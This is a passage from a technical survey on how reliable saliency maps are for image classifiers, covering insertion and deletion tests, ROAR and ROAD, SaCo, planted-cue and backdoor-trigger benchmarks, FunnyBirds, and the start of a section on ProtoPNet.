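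Insertion and deletion scores often disagree like this. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* compares 11 methods on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. In its ResNet-50 results, Grad-CAM has the best insertion score (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165). Guided IG, a variant of Integrated Gradients, has the best deletion score (0.038) but ranks seventh on insertion (0.279). Shu's training method also improved insertion and worsened deletion on Oxford-IIIT Pet.

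The texture of the maps is probably part of the reason. Grad-CAM highlights a compact blob, so the insertion test starts by revealing an intact piece of bird, which a network can easily recognize. A gradient map highlights thousands of scattered pixels. Blacking them out covers the bird in speckles, which can ruin the prediction even if those particular pixels don't matter much. Revealing them on a blank background gives the network almost nothing it can use. If this explanation is right, the scores partly measure how coarse a map is.

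### Pictures with holes

As with the greyed-out beak, a falling curve may reflect the unfamiliar holes rather than the missing evidence. The choice of fill can also reverse the ranking of two maps. Suppose a picture shows a black crow against a white sky, and one map ranks the crow first while the other ranks the sky first. With black fill, deleting the crow changes nothing, but deleting the sky leaves an entirely black picture, so the map that ranks the sky first scores better. With white fill, deleting the sky changes nothing, but deleting the crow erases it, so the map that ranks the crow first scores better.

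The choice of fill can have a large effect on real scores. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, made and scored maps for 500 ImageNet pictures twice, first with a plain fill and then with a blurred copy of each picture. One method's insertion score rose from 0.487 to 0.628. That difference is bigger than many papers report between competing methods, so insertion scores from papers with different fills are not comparable.

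Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, ran two tests on the same saliency maps for a vision transformer. In the first, they replaced pixels with a mean colour, starting from the least important, and averaged the class probability along the way. In the second, they kept only the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest from their surroundings. Integrated Gradients ranked eighth out of ten in the first test and fourth in the second, while LeGrad, a method for transformers, ranked fourth and then eighth. The tests also hid different amounts of the picture, so the fill may not be the only reason the rankings changed.

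One proposed fix is to train the network on pictures with pixels already removed. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) does this with a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test picture with a mean colour, trains a new network on the altered pictures and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls a lot, the removed pixels must have held information that the rest of the picture can't replace. Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking.

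ROAR tests a different network from the one the maps explain. Suppose the original network recognizes a species by its head, and a good saliency method marks the head in every picture. With all the heads removed, the new network can learn to use the wing, so accuracy hardly drops. ROAR would then score the method poorly even though its maps were correct. It measures how much information about the label is left in the pictures, which depends on the dataset as well as on the original network. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since testing ten methods at five levels of removal means training 50 new networks.

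The holes can also give the answer away. If a map covers a heron exactly, replacing those pixels leaves a grey hole in the shape of a heron, and a retrained network can learn to read the outline. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this leakage strongly affects the results of such tests. Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes harder to detect and leaves the network as it is. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours,

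$$x_p=\sum_{q\in N(p)}w_{pq}\,x_q$$

where the weights add up to 1, solves these equations for all the missing pixels together, and adds a little noise. If two pixels are missing between brightnesses of 10 and 40, for example, they become roughly 20 and 30. Rong and colleagues found that different versions of the removal test then agreed better with one another, at a small fraction of the cost of retraining.

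ROAD also has weaknesses. Averaging restores whatever can be predicted from the surrounding pixels, so a hole in the middle of a bunting's plain blue back turns blue again. If the network relies on that blue, the test will wrongly suggest that the removed pixels don't matter. When 90% of the pixels are missing, averaging instead produces a smear that looks nothing like a training photograph, even if it has no sharp edges.

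Researchers using ROAD still have to decide how much of the picture to hide. When Trędowicz and colleagues refined their method's mask for 50 steps, it scored 79.6% on the test that keeps the top 10% of pixels. After 500 steps, it scored only 73.1%. The longer refinement had made the mask smaller, so it ranked fewer pixels, but the test still kept 10% of the picture.

### Telling good maps from random ones

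A useful test should at least give a random map a poor score. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) checked whether four common measures do this, all of which remove pixels cumulatively. They used ten saliency methods, three vision transformers, and images from ImageNet and two collections of small photographs. Random maps scored about as well as some advanced methods, and in several cases better.

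A test by Wu and colleagues on a photograph of a linnet, a small finch, suggests why. They removed pixels in the order given by a transformer-specific method, by raw attention weights and by a random map. With all three, the predicted class had lost more than 0.9 of its probability once 30% of the pixels were gone, and removing more changed little, so the three curves were similar for most of their length. Rankings also depend on which pixels are removed first. Integrated Gradients ranked best on the three measures that start with important pixels and worst on the one that starts with unimportant pixels.

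Their own measure, SaCo, hides one group of pixels at a time and restores it before hiding the next. It sorts the pixels into $K$ equal groups by saliency and records each group's total saliency $s_i$ and the drop in probability $d_i$ when that group alone takes on the picture's mean colour. Then it compares every pair, with $i$ as the more salient group:

$$F=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\pm(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}|s_i-s_j|}$$

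The sign is plus if $d_i\ge d_j$ and minus otherwise. Suppose three groups have saliency 6, 3 and 1, and hiding them produces drops of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. The two pairs that include the top group are in the right order and contribute 3 and 5. The remaining pair is in the wrong order and contributes −2, so $F=6/10=0.6$. Unlike deletion, SaCo uses the sizes of the saliency scores, so putting two groups in the wrong order lowers $F$ more when their scores are far apart than when they are close.

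Random maps get an average SaCo score of about zero. With ten groups on ImageNet, the best of the ten methods scored 0.46, attention rollout 0.25, Integrated Gradients 0.16 and Grad-CAM 0.11. But the number of groups affects the ranking. ATTCAT, a method that combines attention with gradients, came sixth with five groups and second with twenty.

SaCo also fails to detect redundancy. In the example with the head and the wing, hiding the wing alone doesn't lower the class score, and neither does hiding the branch. SaCo counts ties as correct, so a map that ranks the branch just below the head gets the same perfect score as one that correctly ranks the wing there. Cumulative deletion would distinguish the two maps, because it hides the wing after the head is already hidden. Wu and colleagues report correlations of only 0.18 to 0.22 between SaCo and the older measures. They take this as a sign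 that SaCo captures something the older measures miss, and it does, but the older measures can also capture effects like this redundancy that SaCo misses.

Researchers can test the measures themselves in the way psychologists test questionnaires. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, treat each picture as a judge who ranks the saliency methods, and ask how well the judges agree. They use Krippendorff's alpha,

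$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means that every picture produces the same ranking of methods, and 0 means that the rankings are effectively random.

They applied this to their own measures, not to deletion or insertion. Each picture is a two-by-two mosaic of two photographs from the target class and two from other classes. One measure, precision, is the share of positive saliency that falls on the two target-class photographs. For a ResNet-50, alpha for precision was 0.88 on mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics from all of ImageNet. For VGG-11, a smaller and older network, it stayed below 0.6. Precision was much lower when the mosaics combined two similar dog breeds, the Bernese and the Greater Swiss mountain dog. This doesn't necessarily mean the maps were wrong, because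 the network may use the same features for both breeds.

High agreement makes a measure reliable but doesn't guarantee that it measures faithfulness. Fresz and colleagues point out that a map that marked one pixel in the right photograph would get a perfect precision score every time. They also found that different measures ranked the methods differently and that no method did well on all of them. So even a reliable ranking can't show which map to trust without an argument that the measure behind it captures faithfulness.

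### Maps built to win the insertion test

Zhang and McMillan investigated what happens when a method pursues the insertion score and nothing else. For each picture, their procedure, called EQO, searches for five nested masks that reveal from 10% to 90% of the pixels. It adjusts each mask $\alpha$ step by step to lower

$$\mathcal L=-f_t\big(\alpha\odot x+(1-\alpha)\odot R\big)+\beta\,\Big|\sum_p\alpha_p-(1-q)P\Big|$$

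Here $f_t$ is the logit of the original prediction, $x$ is the picture, $R$ is the fill, $q$ is the fraction of the picture to hide, and $P$ is the number of pixels. The first term rewards a high logit, and the second keeps the revealed area close to its target size. The saliency map is the average of the five masks.

They tested the maps on ImageNet and CUB-200-2011 with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The last two columns of the table show a further test in which they removed part of the network. VM and IBM are two constrained versions of EQO.

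| Method | Insertion, CUB (VGG-16 / ResNet-50) | Insertion, ImageNet (VGG-16 / ResNet-50) | Insertion kept after channel removal, ImageNet, VGG-16 | The same, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.728 / 0.612 | 0.453 / 0.563 | 39% | 43% |
| RISE | 0.697 / 0.583 | 0.431 / 0.480 | 36% | 38% |
| EQO, unconstrained | 0.778 / 0.772 | 0.729 / 0.849 | 79% | 82% |
| EQO with VM | 0.724 / 0.634 | 0.512 / 0.590 | 36% | 42% |
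| EQO with IBM | 0.753 / 0.647 | 0.566 / 0.626 | 42% | 46% |

Unconstrained EQO had the best insertion score in every setting, by a wide margin on ImageNet, so its maps would count as the most faithful if insertion were the only measure. But its deletion scores were the worst of all, apart from one tie. Its maps also look like scattered fragments. In a check on 100 pictures, the largest connected patch held only 2.4% of the most salient pixels.

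To find out how these maps achieve their scores, Zhang and McMillan removed the parts of the network that had supported its original prediction. A channel is the output of one filter, and the last block of features has 512 channels in VGG-16 and 2,048 in ResNet-50. For each picture, they proceeded as follows:

1. Show the network the whole, unaltered photograph.
2. Switch off the channel whose loss lowers the probability of the predicted class the most.
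3. Repeat with the remaining channels until the probability has fallen to half its original value or less.
4. Leave those channels off and run the insertion test again.
5. Divide the new insertion score by the old one.

The result is the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{A_{-S}}{A}$$

where $A$ is the ordinary insertion score and $A_{-S}$ the score without the set of channels $S$. Since the same removal at least halves the probability for the full photograph, a partly revealed picture that works through the same features should also lose about half its score or more. With the ordinary methods in this comparison, the loss was 54% to 64%. Unconstrained EQO lost only 18% to 21%. On ResNet-50 that leaves it with an insertion score of roughly 0.70, higher than Grad-CAM's score with every channel intact.

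On CUB with VGG-16, unconstrained EQO kept 74% of its score and Grad-CAM kept 48%. Removing the same number of random channels from VGG-16 changed almost nothing, so the losses don't come merely from damaging the network. Zhang and McMillan call the effect pathway rerouting, meaning that the partly revealed picture produces the original label through different features inside the network.

The effect is easier to see in a test that starts from a completely black image. The test ran the method with each of the 999 ImageNet classes that the network did not already predict for that image as the target. The fill was a different plain colour, so the method could only arrange the two colours into a pattern. With unconstrained EQO, VGG-16 predicted the target class in 94.7% of cases, ResNet-50 in 97.1%, and DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, in 99.5%. A black image contains no objects, so the evidence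 for the target class must have come from the shape of the mask. When the same thing happens with a photograph, a high insertion score is weak evidence about the pixels that the mask reveals.

The proposed fix, ClipGrad, restricts each step of the search for masks without changing the network. The strict version, VM (value matching), blocks any adjustment that would move a neuron's activation further from its value for the original photograph. If a neuron had an activation of 2.0 for the photograph and now has 2.5, the search may lower it but not raise it. The looser version, IBM (inactivated binary matching), only stops the search from raising the activations of neurons that were inactive for the photograph.

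Both versions brought the ratio back into the range of ordinary methods and reduced success on black pictures to 0.4% or less. They also removed much of EQO's lead on insertion, but IBM still beat every ordinary method in all four settings. The two checks can disagree. A third version, AVM, had a normal-looking ratio of 0.42 on VGG-16 but still produced the requested class from black pictures 95.2% of the time.

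Zhang and McMillan conclude that output tests are necessary but insufficient. If revealing the top-ranked pixels has no effect on the output, the map doesn't identify pixels that control the prediction under that change. Even if the output rises, the pixels may have raised it through a mechanism that played no part in the original decision.

The EQO map is faithful to exactly what it optimizes, which is the effect of revealing pixels on that fill in that order. But this kind of faithfulness can be of little use, because people look at a map of a bunting to learn how the network classified the photograph, not how it would classify a peculiar pattern of fragments.

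The experiment doesn't show that ordinary saliency methods reroute in this way, since their ratios were low and EQO was designed to exploit the score. The ratio also depends on switching channels off completely, which may put the network in an unnatural state, and there is no threshold at which a map counts as unfaithful. On DeiT-Small, where Zhang and McMillan masked image patches instead of channels, the ratio didn't separate unconstrained EQO (0.45) from two established methods (0.46 and 0.47). Zhang and McMillan also leave open whether a more careful fill, such as ROAD's, would limit the exploit.

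The problem matters more as researchers begin to train methods on the scores. Schinagl and colleagues train a separate network to produce maps with low deletion and high insertion scores. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, its maps averaged 0.138 on deletion and 0.611 on insertion across black, grey and blurred fills. Three further steps of optimization on each test picture improved these scores to 0.122 and 0.649, the best in their comparison.

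To guard against shortcuts, they ranked whole squares of the picture during training instead of single pixels, and they penalized isolated peaks. They also report gains on tests they did not train on, including ROAD, and these gains are better evidence than the deletion and insertion scores. Removing channels or starting from a black picture would check for rerouting more directly. Higher scores do not by themselves show that the maps are more useful to people.

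### Different networks, different pixels

SEAMS, the method of Trędowicz and colleagues, deliberately maps what is enough. It looks for a small mask that keeps a chosen output of the network close to its original value. The output can be the probability of the predicted class or one of the network's internal summaries of the picture. The search minimizes

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\big\lVert g(\tilde x)-g(x)\big\rVert^2+\lambda a$$

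where $g(x)$ is the output for the original picture, $\tilde x$ the partly replaced picture after small random changes such as cropping and rotation, and $a$ a budget that limits how much of the picture can stay visible. Outside the mask, SEAMS uses a mixture of a blurred copy of the picture and a strongly distorted one. The distorted copy makes it harder for the network to get by on leftover colours and textures.

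When only the top 10% of pixels chosen by SEAMS were kept and ROAD filled in the rest, a vision transformer gave the predicted class an average probability of 74%. DAVE, the runner-up, reached 56%. SEAMS has an advantage here because it optimizes what the test measures. Its masks show well which few pixels are enough, but they could entirely omit the part with a score of 0.8 in the earlier example, since a small mask doesn't need to include a backup.

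Trędowicz and colleagues also compared masks for two ImageNet networks, the transformer ViT-S/16 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny, measuring overlap by intersection over union. When they repeated the search on the same network from different random starting points, the overlap was 0.62 for the transformer and 0.60 for the convolutional network. Between the two networks it was only 0.13, close to the overlap of about 0.11 expected for two random masks that each cover a fifth of the picture. The two networks' masks nevertheless had similar insertion scores (0.82 and 0.78) and almost identical deletion scores (both 0.26).

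They conclude that different architectures rely on different evidence for the same prediction. The repeated searches make it unlikely that the difference is just noise, but redundancy could also explain it. If a starfish has four sufficient regions, two networks could each recognize it from any one of them, while the search finds a different region for each network. Showing each network only the pixels from the other's mask would help distinguish these explanations.

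Networks also differ in how much of a picture they need. Using ReX on ImageNet, Chockler and colleagues found that the pixels sufficient for classification averaged 3% of the picture for a ResNet-50 and 17% for a vision transformer. A person would outline the starfish the same way for either network, so that outline can't be the correct saliency map for both.

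## Do saliency methods find the answer when it is known in advance?

None of the tests so far could compare a map with the right answer, because nobody knew which parts of a photograph the network had used. Researchers can solve this problem by deciding in advance what the network will have to use. For example, they could print a small watermark in the corner of every picture of an indigo bunting, but not on pictures of blue grosbeaks. If a network learns to rely on the watermark, its maps should be red in that corner, and a red patch on the bird would be a mistake.

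A network can still identify the species from the beak when a watermark is present, so the watermark alone doesn't determine which one it uses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues had this problem in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). They trained a network to tell dogs from birds in pictures where the background always matched the label, and assumed that a correct map would mark only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found that a network trained on those pictures could also reach high accuracy from the animal alone, so a map that marked the animal might have been correct.

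### Making the plumage useless

Zhou and colleagues prevent this by making the original picture useless for predicting the label:

1. Take photographs of two species that networks often confuse.
2. Toss a coin for each photograph to decide whether its label is "positive" or "negative", whatever the species.
3. Add a watermark to every positive picture.
4. Train a network on the altered pictures and measure its accuracy on new ones prepared in the same way.
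5. If the accuracy is close to 100%, measure how much of the saliency map falls on the watermark's area.

A network that ignores the watermark would get half the labels right on average. Its chance of reaching 95% by luck on 200 test pictures is below $10^{-43}$, so a network that accurate must be using the watermark. In a negative picture, the correct area includes the empty corner, because the watermark's absence there reveals the label.

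Zhou and colleagues used CUB-200-2011 only to find four pairs of species that a network confused, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. They then collected 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr. Besides watermarks, they tried blurring, noise, and changes in brightness and hue, each applied to a limited area of the image.

They tested the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and two methods that hide parts of the picture, LIME and SHAP. LIME hides random combinations of regions and fits a simple formula to the resulting outputs. SHAP estimates how much the output changes when each region is added to different combinations of the others. For the 70 of 100 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, nearly all the saliency should have fallen in the altered area, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the saliency in altered areas that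 covered 40% of the picture. A map with evenly spread saliency would place 40% there.

A saliency method shouldn't be expected to score exactly 100%. High accuracy shows what decides the label, but the logit may still respond slightly to the bird without changing the label. The measure also adds up absolute scores, so faint noise over a large area can make up a sizeable share of the total. Even so, SHAP's averages imply that a typical pixel in the altered area scored only about three times as high as a typical pixel elsewhere.

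The result also depended on the cue. The maps often marked a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the evidence. As networks learned to use the cue during training, SHAP's share rose clearly for watermarks, but most other combinations of method and cue showed only a weak or noisy trend. SHAP also did better when the watermark was larger, but people most need a map for cues they would not notice themselves.

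In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept each original label with probability $r$, so that the species was partly informative. They derived the share that the cue should receive from Shapley values, which divide a total by averaging what each contributor adds. Suppose $r=0.8$ and a network reaches 100% accuracy with the watermark, up to 80% with only the bird, and 50% with neither. The two contributions are then

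$$v_{\text{mark}}=\tfrac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-0.8)\big]=0.35,\qquad v_{\text{bird}}=\tfrac12\big[(0.8-0.5)+(1-1)\big]=0.15$$

so the watermark should receive at least 70%, or $1.5-r$ in general. SHAP followed this trend for watermarks but not for the other cues. The mismatch is weaker evidence than the experiment with random labels, since these Shapley values divide a network's accuracy over many pictures, while a SHAP map divides its output for one.

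### Red where the digit might have been

Input gradients can mark the wrong place even in very simple pictures. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which every picture has two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other contains a pattern of lines unrelated to the label. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

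Networks learned this task with 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the lines left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the input gradient marked both the digit and the lines. When Shah and colleagues trained new networks on pictures with the digit always at the top, the gradient marked only the digit. The lines were equally useless in both versions, but in the original version they appeared where other pictures had their digit. Shah and colleagues call this effect feature leakage.

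A small example shows how it happens. Suppose a signal can appear in any of five places, with a value of $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, and the remaining places are 0. A network can classify every picture correctly by adding up the five values:

$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5,\qquad x=(0,1,0,0,0),\qquad \nabla f=(1,1,1,1,1)$$

The signal is in the second place, but the gradient is the same everywhere. The gradient is correct for small changes, because adding a faint signal in an empty place would shift the output. But it explains this decision poorly, because the empty places contributed nothing to it.

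A more flexible network could respond only to the place with the signal, but ordinary training need not produce one. Shah and colleagues analyse a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer. Their pictures have $d$ blocks, with the signal in one of the first $d/2$ and slight noise throughout. If training converges, it leads to a classifier with the widest possible margin between the classes. They prove that there is such a classifier whose gradient has the same size in every block that could hold the signal and is zero in the others:

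$$\big\lVert(\nabla_x\mathcal L)_j\big\rVert=\begin{cases}c>0 & j\le d/2\\ 0 & j>d/2\end{cases}$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the training loss. The theorem doesn't say that every trained network ends up there, but a real network with 10,000 hidden units also gave five possible places equal weight.

Leakage disappeared after adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to mislead the network. The same example suggests why. If an adversary can lower each of the five values by 0.35, the sum falls from 1 to −0.75 and the answer flips. A safer network would add up only the part of each value above 0.35. Its gradient for the same picture is $(0,1,0,0,0)$, which marks the right place. Nielsen and colleagues, who used a different measure, did not find that robust networks generally had more faithful maps, so the benefit may not extend to every network or task.

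Shah and colleagues looked for similar failures in photographs with a variant of ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test. They trained one network on only the pixels with the largest gradients in each picture, and another on only those with the smallest. For ten broad ImageNet categories, the network trained on small-gradient pixels was more accurate when they kept less than 40% of each picture. Leakage is a plausible cause, since objects appear in different places in photographs too, but the test can't establish that leakage is responsible because it shares ROAR's weaknesses.

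### Hidden triggers in an ImageNet network

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted cues in a network that recognizes all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For one cue, they pasted a smiley emoji into a few training pictures, relabeled them "bullfrog", and trained the network a little further. Adding the emoji to new pictures then made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Three other patches, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry, worked 92% to 98% of the time.

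They then tested whether saliency maps would highlight these patches. They ran 16 methods on 100 patched pictures, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, and calculated the correlation between each map and the area of the patch. For comparison, they did the same with an edge detector.

Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including the input gradient and LIME, did somewhat better than the edge detector on average. The remaining ten, including Integrated Gradients and Guided Grad-CAM, did not. These are poor results for debugging a network, especially since the pictures provided already contained the trigger. Outside an experiment, anyone debugging a network would first have to come across such a picture.

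However, the correlation can be low even when a map correctly shows what the network used. Each patch covers about 8% of the picture, so a map that marked only a quarter of the patch would score 0.48, even if that quarter was the emoji's mouth and the network used nothing else. The measure probably also favors occlusion, because a moving square tends to produce compact blobs of roughly the right shape.

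Two of the four patches work only on one kind of picture. The green star makes the network label a picture "orangutan" only if it shows a wallet, and the strawberry works only on pictures of red wolves. The network must therefore recognize the wallet as well as the star, so a faithful map should mark both, but the correlation counts any red on the wallet as an error.

### Birds with removable parts

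Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, come closer to the question of how much each part of a bird matters when classifying bird photographs. They designed cartoon-like birds on a computer, with 4 kinds of beak, 3 of eyes, 4 of feet, 9 of tail and 6 of wings, and made 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations into species. The dataset has 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

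Because a computer draws the pictures, it can redraw the same bird without its beak, with no grey square that could confuse the network. Hesse and colleagues also removed random parts from half of the training pictures and accepted as correct every species that matched the remaining parts. A bird without a beak is therefore a normal input for these networks, as the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues requires. The drop in the species' logit when the beak is removed serves as the beak's true importance.

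Hesse and colleagues compare a saliency map with these measurements by adding up the map's scores within each part. They also treat a part as "marked" if it receives more than a certain share of the total. The comparison produces three main scores, each between 0 and 1.

Completeness measures whether the marked parts are enough to identify the species, whether the network gives the same answer when only those parts remain, and whether its answer changes when they are removed. Half of the score depends on leaving out parts and background objects whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%, to prevent a map from scoring well by marking everything.

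Correctness concerns the order of importance. For each picture $n$, it uses the rank correlation $\rho_n$ between the map's five part scores and the five measured drops:

$$\text{correctness}=\frac12+\frac1{2N}\sum_{n=1}^N\rho_n$$

If the true order is beak, wings, tail, eyes, feet, and a map swaps the wings and the tail, the rank correlation is 0.9 and the score is 0.95. A random order scores 0.5 on average, so a score of 0.6 is only slightly better than chance.

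Contrastivity measures whether the map changes correctly with the species it is meant to explain. Suppose the bird in the picture shares its beak and wings with species B, and its tail and feet with species C. The map for B should put more saliency on the beak and wings than the map for C does, and less on the tail and feet. The test includes only pictures where removing these parts affects the two logits in the expected way. Random maps would again score about 0.5.

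The table gives the scores for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, in that order. The last two methods apply only to the transformer.

| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.95 / 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.67 / 0.59 / 0.65 | 0.92 / 0.98 / 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 / 0.74 / 0.81 | 0.75 / 0.55 / 0.70 | 0.93 / 0.78 / 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.79 / 0.70 / 0.78 | 0.73 / 0.56 / 0.79 | 0.83 / 0.61 / 0.75 |
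| Gradient times image | 0.84 / 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.55 / 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.69 / 0.80 / 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.91 / 0.86 / 0.90 | – | – |
| Attention rollout | 0.81 | 0.76 | – |
| Relevance propagation for transformers | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 |

Integrated Gradients did best on average among the methods that work on all three networks. On the transformer, Chefer and colleagues' relevance-propagation method did even better. Both usually found the parts that mattered and connected them with the right species, which is much better than the planted-cue tests on photographs would suggest.

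The methods were much worse at ranking parts by importance. Integrated Gradients scored 0.98 on contrastivity with the ResNet-50, but its correctness of 0.59 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.18. The best correctness in the table, 0.79 for RISE on the transformer, corresponds to 0.58. Even BagNet, a network that classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, reached a correctness of only 0.76. Someone who used these maps to decide whether the beak mattered more than the tail would often be wrong.

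Performance also depended on the network. Grad-CAM was among the best methods on VGG-16, but on the transformer its maps distinguished species no better than random maps did. Ignoring the signs of Integrated Gradients scores lowered contrastivity on all three networks, including from 0.91 to 0.74 on the transformer. Displaying only the size of the scores therefore loses some of the evidence about which species a part supports.

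Small gaps between methods mean little, because retraining the transformer changed the results of some individual completeness checks by more than 0.1. The average of the three main scores moved less, by under 0.04.

The low correctness scores may be partly due to how correctness is measured. The dataset has only 50 species out of 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so by chance about four in five species would have a combination of tail, wings and beak that no other species has. A network can therefore often identify a bird from several different sets of parts, and removing any one part may hardly change the logit. When all five drops are tiny, their order is mostly noise, and even a good map would be unlikely to match it. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing parts one at a time treats them as independent, which real networks don't necessarily do.

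The test also records only the logit of one species, so it may count a part as important even if removing that part leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret warned about this problem with logits.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what to look for. In practice, people often make saliency maps because they worry about a shortcut nobody has thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds.

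The researchers added a cue to one class in the training data: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted how many the network then assigned to the class with the cue. They called a network a shortcut network if more than 85% of the pictures switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did.

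They then compared maps by structural similarity, the measure of local patterns used in the 2018 randomization tests. An ideal map for a network that relies on the tag would mark only the tag. The table gives the results for dog breeds.

| Method | Shortcut network's map and the ideal map, tagged pictures | Normal network's map and the ideal map, tagged pictures | Maps from the two networks, pictures without the tag |
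|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The maps resemble the ideal map almost as much when the network ignores the tag as when it uses the tag, and the input gradient maps resemble it slightly more. A red tag on one of these maps is therefore weak evidence that the network relied on it. Part of the similarity may come from large areas that are blank in both maps, which would inflate both columns of results. The gap was larger for hand X-rays, where guided backpropagation scored 0.81 for the shortcut network and 0.61 for the normal one. The maps showed the blurred background poorly, even when the researchers knew about it.

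The last column is for a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the shortcut. Their numbers support this only indirectly, since similarities of around 0.4 mean that the two networks' maps do look different. But a user normally has one network and no clean copy to compare it with. Two normal networks might also produce different maps, and a difference wouldn't show that a hospital tag was the cause. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations on this task and suggests, more optimistically, that some of them may detect unknown shortcuts.

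Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned some of them about possible shortcuts. For the shortcut network, the median answer was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had been warned. The maps made people less favourable but did not lead them to reject the network. The median was 2 only among people who had been warned and used TCAV, a method that measures the influence of concepts chosen by the user.

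Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise using maps to confirm a suspected cue, by collecting pictures that contain it and making maps for the class that goes with it. But anyone who suspects a hospital tag can also add it to other pictures and count how many labels change, which is how Adebayo and colleagues classified their own networks. This test gives a more direct answer than the map, and the false alarms in the table suggest that it is also safer.

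### Are planted cues a fair test?

A saliency method that fails to find a watermark or an emoji could still be useful on ordinary photographs. The shortcuts in those photographs, such as the water behind a duck, vary from picture to picture, and classifiers usually combine them with other evidence.

Casper and colleagues point out that planted triggers may be easier to find than real faults, because they tend to create unusually strong associations. If a method can't locate a bright patch that controls 95% of the answers, there is little reason to expect it to do better with a faint cue that matters only some of the time. Passing such a test would prove much less than failing it, because a method that finds an emoji may still miss harder cases.

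The reply is convincing for compact, visible cues, but some planted cues are hard to highlight. A missing watermark leaves nothing to highlight, and a blurred background has no clear outline. The networks that Zhou and colleagues trained on random labels may also behave differently from networks that learned real species. Failures on these tests show that a method can miss such cues, but they don't show how often it would miss the cues in an ordinary dataset.

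The rendered birds avoid some of these problems, since the network has to use several ordinary-looking parts instead of one odd patch. Hesse and colleagues' results hardly changed when they tried more realistic backgrounds and textures, but they still recommend also testing on natural photographs. These experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and mostly used convolutional networks. The exception was ViT-B/16, where Grad-CAM's contrastivity dropped, which suggests that a method tested on one kind of network may not work on another.

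Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers test a saliency method before using it on a network that matters. Developers can plant a cue in their own data, train a similar network that has to use the cue, and see whether the maps mark it. A developer worried about blurred backgrounds would need to plant a blur, because a method that finds watermarks may still miss a blur.

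## Are networks built to explain themselves more reliable?

The experiments with planted cues used a separate formula to infer what a finished network had done, and the inference was often wrong. Some researchers have instead designed classifiers whose structure supplies the explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced one of the best-known designs, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* (2018), and stated that its explanations "are actually used during classification". If that is true of the whole explanation, nobody needs to test separately whether it is faithful.

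### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

ProtoPNet is a part-prototype network, a classifier that scores an image by comparing its patches with learned example patches, called prototypes. Chen and colleagues trained it on CUB-200-2011 and Stanford Cars. With ten prototypes per class, the bird version has 2,000. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph, 224 by 224 pixels, into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
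2. The network measures the distance $d$ between each cell's list and each prototype, which is a list of the same length, and converts it into a similarity score.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores.
4. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up to get the logit for each class. The weights start at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others, and training later adjusts them.

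The similarity score is

$$s=\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$$

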